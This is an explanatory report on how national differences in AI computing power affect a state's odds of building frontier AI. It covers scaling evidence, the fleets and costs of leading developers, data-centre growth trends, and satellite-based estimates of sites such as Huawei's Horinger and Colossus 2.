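# National gaps in AI computing power and a state's chances of building frontier AI

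## Why a state's computing power bears on its chance of building frontier AI

The most capable AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, come from developers with access to very large numbers of specialised chips. Few countries have much of this computing power, or compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, draws on customs records in its data collection *Geopolitics of AI* to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This uneven distribution among countries is known as the compute divide.

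A frontier model is one that matches the best known model in capability or trails it by no more than a stated number of months. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains such models. A state short of compute is less likely to be home to a frontier developer. How much less likely depends on how compute affects a model's capability and on how "reaching the frontier" is defined.

### Training, running and the units of compute

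A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word). In training, the developer feeds the model text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, and usually further practice on set tasks, the model can write, translate or program. Running the model, called inference, doesn't change the parameters but takes computing power every time someone uses it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*, a set of estimates for the largest developers, also counts research as a use of computing power. A developer that put all its chips into one training run would therefore have none left for inference, research or other training.

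Training and inference consist essentially of multiplications and additions, so many that speed depends on doing many at once. An accelerator is a chip specialised for this, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives $34,000 as the release price of Nvidia's 2022 H100, and puts the number of chips a frontier project needs at tens to hundreds of thousands.

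The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, such as 1.5 × 2.25. A common rule of thumb is that the total equals six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which gives about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. If a thousand of them averaged 40% of that speed, a run of this size would take 12 days. Ten thousand could finish it in little more than a day. More importantly here, they could complete a run ten times as large in the same 12 days.

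Real stocks contain many kinds of chips, so analysts convert them to a common unit. For its public database *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak rate of eight-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips to get H100-equivalents (H100e). Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's peak rate, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because chips in use can fall short of the specifications it is based on. Software is one reason. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that the maturity of a chip's software determines how much of the hardware developers use.

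### What more training compute buys

According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, more compute, along with more power and data, has consistently led to better models. Models improve in a regular pattern that researchers call a scaling law, with each tenfold increase in compute adding roughly one step of improvement. A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute is therefore only one step behind.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much a language model's performance improves with more training compute. They compared the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Their regression separated the effect of compute from the effects of release date, which stands for progress shared by the whole field,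 and company, which stands for private know-how. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period in the data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best of the last, training compute grew about 5,000-fold and the score, corrected for guessing, rose from 30% to 85%. Over the same years, better shared methods raised performance only as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute would have. Mertens and colleagues expect developers without superior access to compute to fall behind at the frontier.

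The result is a weaker guide to current models. Its compute figures for large proprietary models are estimates by outsiders, though leaving those models out did not change the pattern. More seriously, the sample excludes reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and have since come to dominate the frontier. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still more than any other factor. Across all 809 models, large and small, compute accounted for only 32% of the variation in scores. A shortage of compute therefore puts a developer at a disadvantage but does not determine its rank.

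### Installed compute and the compute gap

Chips help a state build frontier AI only once they are running, so installed compute counts accelerators that are in place and powered, not those announced or ordered. Even chips that have reached the buyer may take time to come online. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) relays an extreme case from Reuters, in which about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China, where the government had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so these chips amount to about 600,000 H100e, but none of them count as installed compute. Import approval alone would not change this, because the chips would also need power. Each H200 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so running them all would take about 0.84 gigawatts,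 a little less than the output of a large nuclear reactor.

The compute gap is the leader's compute divided by a state's. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has roughly 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. The gap between these two sites is about 14. National shares of compute since 2022, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, give a gap of about 7. The size of the gap depends on whether one compares single sites or national totals, because a country may hold many chips and still have no site comparable to the leader's.

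### Why the unit is the state

Companies build the models, but the case for counting compute by country is that governments control the territory, much of the power supply, chip export licences, and often part of the funding. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 paper, compares access to compute with access to the internet and undersea cables, perhaps even to energy infrastructure, and describes growing government efforts to influence its distribution between countries.

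AI developers cannot manage alone, partly because they need so much electricity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that, if past growth continued, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors supply. That much power requires permits, transmission lines and power plants, all of which depend on public decisions. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, argue that China's vast expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. The extra power helps only to the extent that China has good chips to use it, and Cottier and Bye point out that Huawei, despite the energy available to it, trails Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency because of American export controls.

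US export controls have covered advanced AI chips broadly since October 2022. According to Epoch AI, Washington tightened them in 2023 and again in April 2025, then partly loosened them later that year. The United States and several allies also restrict exports of chipmaking machines. The importing government can influence whether chips enter the country too, as the Hong Kong stockpile illustrates.

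Spending public money is the most available way for states that make no chips to gain computing power. *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, describes an Indian scheme in which the government funds access to a pool of about 18,000 GPUs, with subsidies for domestic start-ups and researchers. It also reports that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has allocated more than $40 billion to AI. India's whole pool would be at or below the low end of the range of GPUs needed for a single frontier project, and the Saudi sum has to cover models, energy and semiconductors as well as data centres.

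Country totals for compute do not establish who owns or controls it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries occupy them. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while activity on Swiss territory accounts for one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a company's headquarters nor activity on a country's territory is enough alone to establish government control. Similarly, the Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* covers chips sold to companies based in China and does not imply that the state owns them.

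A state's computing power can mean hosted compute, which is on its territory, owned compute, which belongs to its organisations, or usable compute, which its developers can train on. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, the chips are hosted compute for Malaysia, owned compute for the United States and usable compute for China.

### Leading, matching and staying close

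A state's chance of building frontier AI is the probability that, by a given date, at least one developer under its jurisdiction will have trained a model that meets a given standard. The standard may be having the best known model, matching it, or staying within some number of months of it, and in ordinary usage "frontier" can mean any of these. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) states that China "sits at the frontier of the global model race". Two months later, in *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) estimated the American lead at three to six months, stretching to nine as Washington and the American laboratories restricted access to chips and model outputs. The two descriptions are compatible, since on Parekh's estimates China does not lead but stays within a year of the best model.

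A country's capability lag is how many months after the leading country its models reach the same score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many AI tests into one scale. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5 as the record holder in August 2025, with 150 points, and GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, with about 158.6. A country that first reached 150 on the day GPT-5.4 Pro was released would have had a lag of seven months. It is harder to tell whether a model leads or only matches another when their uncertainty ranges overlap. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December 2025 and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 156.2 in February 2026, but the older model's range extends up to 157.2 and the newer model's starts at 153.7.

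A developer that leads is also within six months of the best model, so loosening the standard can't lower a state's odds. Any number of states can be within a year of the leader, but barring ties, only one can lead on a given date. All states' chances of leading therefore add up to at most 100%, and a rise in one state's chance comes at the expense of others.

Developers that follow the frontier also need less compute. Mertens and colleagues found that the training compute of the smallest model to reach a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers over the period they studied, and close to 8,000-fold when they included small developers. The 50-fold figure overstates the saving because the series ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, a cut-down version of a larger model whose own training compute isn't counted. Followers can also train on a stronger model's answers, a practice called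 distillation, which Parekh lists among the ways Chinese companies have kept close to the American frontier. Such methods reduce the compute a later developer needs to reach a given level, but they do much less for a developer that wants to get there first, because it has no stronger model to learn from.

### What a state gives up by holding back

A state's odds of building frontier AI matter most when other states ask it to forgo frontier development. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would bind each party not to develop AI far beyond human ability "by any means", and not to permit work that materially advances toward it. A state that signs gives up only a chance of success, so it should discount the value of success by the probability of achieving it. That probability is its odds of leading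 if only the leader gets the prize, or its better odds of staying close if a trailing model would serve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that signatories' incentives may depend sensitively on the capability gap between the leading state and the next. For states further back, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses offering a share in AI resources and technology as an inducement to join. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which members would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to states that had not shown compliance with international safeguards. For a state that refuses to join, the relevant odds are those it would have with restricted access to chips, which may be well below its odds today.

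## How much compute a frontier developer uses

To judge a country's shortage of compute, one must know how much a frontier developer uses. Discussions confuse three amounts: the compute used for one final training run, the capacity of the largest single site, and the capacity of a developer's whole fleet. A leading developer's fleet is nearly ten times the size of the stock it needs for a final run, so a country with enough compute for that run would still fall far short of the developer's total capacity.

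### The size of a training run

The compute in a training run is the product of four quantities:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

Take 100,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose they average 35% of peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. The run then comes to

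100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The H100 is twice as fast with eight-bit numbers as with sixteen-bit numbers, and H100-equivalents use the eight-bit rate. A developer that trained in eight bits at the same 35% utilization would therefore get 5.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the same chips in 90 days.

The sixteen-bit example is about half the size of the largest training run with a well-documented estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its predecessor, Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

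Developers of closed models have disclosed little since then, and larger runs have very probably taken place. A comment under the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* applies the same formula to the 2026 flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI. It assumes that 200,000 H100s, drawing about 300 megawatts, train for three months in eight-bit precision at 40% of peak speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, also on LessWrong, gives the same figure for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and projects about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2028.

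Outsiders calculated these figures from assumed inputs, but the results are roughly consistent with the longer record. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. Fivefold growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year later, about twice the outside estimate of 1.3 × 10²⁷. That estimate is a reasonable, perhaps slightly low, guess at the compute used to train a flagship model in 2026.

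### The run and the fleet

A developer's fleet is all the compute it uses, at however many sites, for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Fleet, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
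| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate the number of chips from these figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same mix that Nvidia was selling at the time, then divides by the power each type draws in a server. A second method divides OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion by the rental price of a chip, which gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the first result. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain because their parent companies also use their chips for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see, and Google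 rents many out.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's fleet amounted to 10–15% of the AI compute in operation worldwide. Most of the uncertainty is in the world total. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and OpenAI had 11%; if it takes six months, about 12 million were running and OpenAI had 14%. All five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute. Smaller developers, recommendation systems and models for images, biology and robotics probably used much of the rest.

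A training run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would have occupied just over a tenth of OpenAI's fleet for three months. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to serving users and the other half to research and development. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and finds the same pattern at other developers.

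A developer's total compute use can grow even when its final training run shrinks, so tracking only final runs can be misleading. GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it probably took more to develop once experiments are included, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

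Developers experiment so much because mistakes are expensive to discover in a large run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who regards such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. Grok 4 may show what happens when a developer does too few. xAI trained it in the largest known run, on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method. xAI also had the smallest fleet of the five at the end of 2025. However, one case can't show whether the cause was a shortage of experiments, experienced staff or good data.

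A newcomer is usually limited by the size of its fleet, especially the part available for research. A state might assemble 200,000 H100e for three months by renting them or by clearing other users off a national facility. Keeping several times as many busy with experiments year after year is much harder. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100e, more than four times what the final training run would have needed.

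A newcomer can reasonably leave out the other half, since it doesn't have OpenAI's roughly one billion users to serve. It may also need fewer experiments if it only wants to stay close to the frontier, because it can adopt methods that others have tested and published. But serving users brings in money for more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the company signed contracts for several gigawatts of new capacity that April. A national developer without customers would depend on its government or investors to pay for its whole research fleet and any expansion.

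### What it costs

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training the most advanced models in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a figure growing 2.4-fold a year. About half of that is for GPUs, and the rest is for other hardware and energy. The estimate includes the chips' cost only in proportion to how much of their working life each training run uses.

Rental prices give a similar figure. A 90-day run on 200,000 H100e takes 432 million chip-hours. Epoch AI's documentation gives a central estimate of $1.95 per chip-hour for what Anthropic paid in 2024, which would put the cost of the run at about $840 million. Rental prices rose by around 30% in 2026, so $1 billion is a reasonable round figure for a flagship run.

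A large site costs far more. The biggest by computing capacity is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which SpaceXAI owns and shares with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates its capacity at 1.11 million H100e, its capital cost at $35.8 billion and the power capacity of its computing hardware at 946 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses typically add 20–40% at peak, so the site as a whole may need 1.1 to 1.3 gigawatts. (A summary page that Epoch AI updated in November 2026 gives 1.5 million H100e for the largest site, which does not match its own site-by-site estimates.)

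Colossus 2 costs about $32,000 and needs about 0.85 kilowatts per H100e. At those rates, a site just big enough to complete a run of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months would cost about $6.4 billion and need 170 megawatts for its hardware. A research fleet like OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would cost about $28 billion and need 740 megawatts. Several governments and sovereign wealth funds could afford the smaller sum, and a few could afford the larger, if they could obtain the chips.

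A data center's power draw alone is a poor guide to its computing capacity. According to the November 2026 figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the hardware at the Anthropic-Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than Colossus 2, but provides only 818,000 H100e. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, provides 1.02 million H100e with 824 megawatts. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do less arithmetic per watt than the newer Nvidia chips at the other two sites. A state that can only get less efficient chips needs more electricity to reach the same capacity.

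Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. SpaceXAI built Colossus 2 faster. It began clearing land in February 2025, had 278,000 H100e running by October and reached 1.11 million in June 2026, less than sixteen months after it started. To get power quickly, it installed gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. A determined state has some advantage here over a private company because it controls its own permits.

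A leading developer spends tens of billions of dollars a year on compute. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A final training run costing $1 billion would use about 2% of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget.

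### Whether a run can use several sites

A state needs at least one very large facility if a training run has to fit inside one site, but several medium-sized ones are enough if developers can spread the run across sites.

Training is difficult to spread across distant sites because the chips must exchange data so often. Each group of chips processes its own share of the text and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The groups then have to combine their results before the next step, and a run has a great many steps. Fast cables keep the delay short inside a building. Between distant sites, the data take longer to arrive and the links carry less, so chips sit idle and achieve a smaller share of their peak speed. Developers can reduce this loss by combining results less often, which makes training somewhat less efficient, or by laying more fibre, which costs money. Later training,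 in which a model is trained on its attempts at set tasks, is easier to divide because separate sites can generate the attempts and send back only the results.

Google has already trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across several clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2*, a 2025 brief, singles out Google as especially skilled at training across data centres. But separate clusters can be close together. Epoch AI's survey of data centres counts buildings as one site if they are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometres apart. Epoch AI was more cautious in June 2026 about linking whole campuses into one training cluster, saying that developers had demonstrated it below frontier scale but that it was still uncommon.

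The largest AI computing sites currently have more capacity than a single flagship training run needs. If all of Colossus 2 trained a model in eight-bit precision at 40% of peak for three months, it could perform about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times the estimate for a 2026 flagship run. A site less than a fifth as large could have hosted that run. Owners of giant sites often divide them among several users and tasks, as SpaceXAI does.

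The margin will not last if runs keep growing. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the LessWrong projection for 2028, would need about 3.2 million H100e for three months. A developer could instead use 1.1 million for nine months, but Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can finish with a better model. The length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and, on that trend, will reach nine months around 2027. After that, larger runs will require more chips at once, in bigger sites or more sites.

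A state could train a model of the 2026 generation at one site of around 200,000 H100e, or at a few smaller sites close together, so it doesn't need the world's largest data centre. For the models of 2028, it would need either a site on the scale of Colossus 2 or the ability to train across campuses, which few developers have shown they can do.

### How fast the requirement is rising

In August 2024 the largest AI data centre had the computing power of about 80,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). By late May 2026 the record was 760,000, and Colossus 2 passed a million within weeks. Epoch AI fitted a trend to the ten record-holders up to May and found that the record doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year. The rate is uncertain because there are so few data points. When Epoch varied the data within their margins of error, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

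Growth will probably pause before it resumes. The same analysis expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when two sites of about 3.5 million H100e or more would return growth to the trend. One is at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and the other is Hyperion, which Meta is building. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100e, which makes a full return to the trend less likely.

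The world's total stock of AI compute has also grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to a January 2026 estimate from Epoch AI. The match between the two rates is a coincidence. Epoch AI reports that new capacity, the compute in chips sold each quarter, grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Stock can outpace new capacity because a year's growth in the stock depends on how large the additions are compared with what was there before:

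growth of stock = 1 + (additions during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year)

Additions surged in 2023 and were very large relative to the small existing stock. Suppose the stock starts at 1 and gains 2.3 in a year, growing 3.3-fold. If additions then rise 2.5-fold a year, the stock gains 5.75 the next year and reaches about 9, a 2.7-fold increase. The year after, it gains 14.4 and reaches 23.4, a 2.6-fold increase. The stock's growth rate therefore falls towards that of additions. The record fits this pattern. The stock about tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the growth of computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a November 2026 finding. The safer rate for forecasts is therefore 2.5-fold.

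When a stock of chips grows this fast, old chips soon make up little of it. At 3.3-fold growth a year, chips less than two years old make up 91% of the stock, and at 2.6-fold they make up 85%. A latecomer is therefore at little disadvantage for having bought nothing in 2022. Its position depends on the share of new chips it can get, which also determines its catch-up time, the number of years it needs to match the leader.

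Forecasts of the largest machines have so far erred on the low side. In April 2025 *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading machine was doubling every nine months, with 1.6 times as many chips each year, 1.9 times the hardware cost and twice the power. The forecast mentioned earlier, of 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts in June 2030, extends those rates. Working backwards from it gives the values the leading machine should have had in June 2026, which can be set beside Colossus 2:

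| | Path to the 2030 forecast, June 2026 | Colossus 2, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 305,000 | at least 440,000 |
| Cost | $15 billion (hardware) | $36 billion (whole site) |
| Power | 0.56 GW | 0.95 GW |

The comparison somewhat favors Colossus 2, since its cost includes buildings and its three users may not run it as one machine. Even so, construction was about nine months ahead of the forecast in both chips and power. Plans for 2028 suggest that the lead in power will disappear. The largest site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach 2.26 gigawatts in the second quarter of 2028, while the path to the forecast reaches 2.25 gigawatts that June. Sites of this size take about two years to build, so few that are not yet under construction could overtake Fairwater by then. The forecast for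 2030 still looks reasonable for power, though capacity would have to double twice in two years to get from 2.26 to 9 gigawatts.

The leading developers' fleets are growing faster than the world's stock of AI compute. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI interprets as another fourfold increase in compute. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e. A state that spent 2026 building a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the start of the year would end the year with about a quarter of OpenAI's compute.

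A developer's compute can't quadruple every year for long when the world's total only triples. Epoch AI illustrates this with two companies that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as chip production, which is already a strain to finance. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and in June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that investment by five hyperscalers (the companies that own the very large cloud fleets) would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. A slowdown would make the frontier easier to keep up with. Until then, the two companies' growing share of the world's chips leaves a smaller share for everyone else, including states trying to build their own fleets.

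## Estimating national compute from data centres

Companies seldom publish how many AI chips they run in each country, but they can't easily hide the buildings. A campus of 100,000 chips needs rows of cooling units, backup generators and a grid connection, and most of this equipment stands outdoors. Researchers can use such evidence to estimate the compute at each site, then add up the sites to estimate how much compute a country hosts, whoever owns or uses the chips.

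### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI runs the main public survey of this kind. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find candidate sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and satellite images. A large building with external cooling units, a row of diesel generators and an electrical substation is probably a data centre rather than a warehouse or factory. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite show when builders clear the land and put on the roof. Commercial images, at 30 centimetres per pixel or finer, show how many fans each cooling unit has.

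The fans are useful because nearly all the electricity a chip draws turns into heat, which the cooling equipment must remove. Epoch AI studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to learn how capacity depends on the type of unit and the number and size of its fans. It then calculates

hardware power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, which implies 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit for the building gives a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

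Few sites can be checked this neatly, but permits and company statements often help. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists the number and size of the generators. Owners often install enough to cover peak demand, though this is becoming less common at the largest sites. For OpenAI's Abilene campus, Epoch AI had six estimates based on different kinds of evidence. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

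The next step is from power to chips:

number of chips = hardware power ÷ (rated power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

With an overhead of 1.74, Epoch AI's usual figure for chips not made by Nvidia, 100 megawatts can run about 57,000 chips rated at one kilowatt each. If the owner has not said which chips it installed, Epoch AI infers the type from what the owner was buying a quarter earlier. It assumes, for example, that a Microsoft site that opened in the second quarter of 2025 uses Nvidia B200s. Converting the chips to H100e then gives the site's compute.

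Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A misidentified machine can cause a much larger error. When researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, their model put the building at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Outsiders would struggle to catch such errors because Epoch AI publishes its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, a gap the Federation of American Scientists points out in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies.

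### Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei's site at Horinger is a harder case than most American sites because fewer documents are available. Builders began clearing land there in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, counts three AI buildings in operation:

| Date | Building that opened | Hardware power, whole site | Compute, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
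| May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |

The dates depend on small visual clues. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan leaves coloured traces. In March 2026 Building 4 had its cooling towers, but no vapour rose from them and a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI did not count it until May, when images showed coloured traces on the fans and cars parked in front. Building 5 accounts for about half of the site's compute, so wrongly judging it idle would nearly halve the site's estimated total.

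The power estimate is also uncertain. If the usual uncertainty factor of 1.4 applies, the true figure is probably between 121 and 238 megawatts, which would power 58,000 to 113,000 H100e of the same chips.

Epoch AI also multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole Horinger development zone, but Huawei may have filled more or fewer of the racks in its AI buildings. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100e. The 76% adjustment probably explains why Cottier and Bye give a higher figure, up to 286 megawatts for AI at the campus. Multiplying 286 by 76% gives 217 megawatts, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects the site to have once Building 2 opens in late December 2026.

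The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 104,700 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 7,700 of the older 910B. Together they can perform 1.6 × 10²⁰ eight-bit operations a second, or 81,000 H100e. Other chips would do far more or far less with the same electricity, as a comparison of four sites shows. The figures for Abilene come from Epoch AI's log of revisions and those for Omaha from its *Google Omaha*. Those for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, come from a September 2026 copy of the survey data held by Globaia (2026), which charts such data.

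| Site | Main chips | Hardware power | Compute | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Zhangbei | Nvidia H20 | 169 MW | 32,000 H100e | 190 |
| Huawei Horinger | Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | 480 |
| Google Omaha | Several generations of TPU | 237 MW | 199,000 H100e | 840 |
| OpenAI Abilene | Nvidia B300 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e | 1,240 |

The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Horinger's 170 megawatts would support about 32,000 H100e if the site ran H20s, and about 210,000 if it ran the chips used at Abilene. Analysts sometimes get the chip type wrong. In November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for another Huawei site, at Wuhu in eastern China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Its estimate of the site's power barely changed, but it now assumed a mix of chips that included about 84,000 H20s. On the same day it lowered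 its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 H100e.

Epoch AI estimates every site's cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of hardware power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Horinger's cost of $6.4 billion therefore adds no independent evidence. Zhangbei has the same estimated cost, with less than half of Horinger's compute. Huawei makes its own chips, so its actual spending could be quite different.

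The estimate that Horinger has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 uses Epoch AI's earlier figure of 1.11 million H100e for the American site. In late November Epoch AI raised that figure to 1.475 million, the source of the 1.5 million mentioned earlier, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Even with every rack full and power at the top of its likely range, Horinger would have about 149,000 H100e, a tenth of the latest figure for Colossus 2. Only a very different set of chips would bring the two sites much closer.

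### Adding up the sites

*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, published in April 2025, was the first large attempt to compare countries in this way. It covered about 500 systems that started up between 2019 and early 2025, along with some older ones. Each system had to be on one campus and, when it first ran, have at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer. The United States had about 75% of the total performance and China 15%.

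Those shares are now out of date, since the leading machine at the time had only 200,000 chips. They were uncertain even when new, because the dataset captured only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. That is enough to estimate national shares only if the missing systems were distributed among countries like the recorded ones. According to the paper, they broadly were. Without that assumption, a recorded American share of 75% at 15% coverage is compatible with a true share anywhere from 11% to 96%.

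Epoch AI's current survey covers fewer but much larger sites. It grew from 75 sites in early August 2026 to 86 in September and 99 by late November. These 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts of hardware power.

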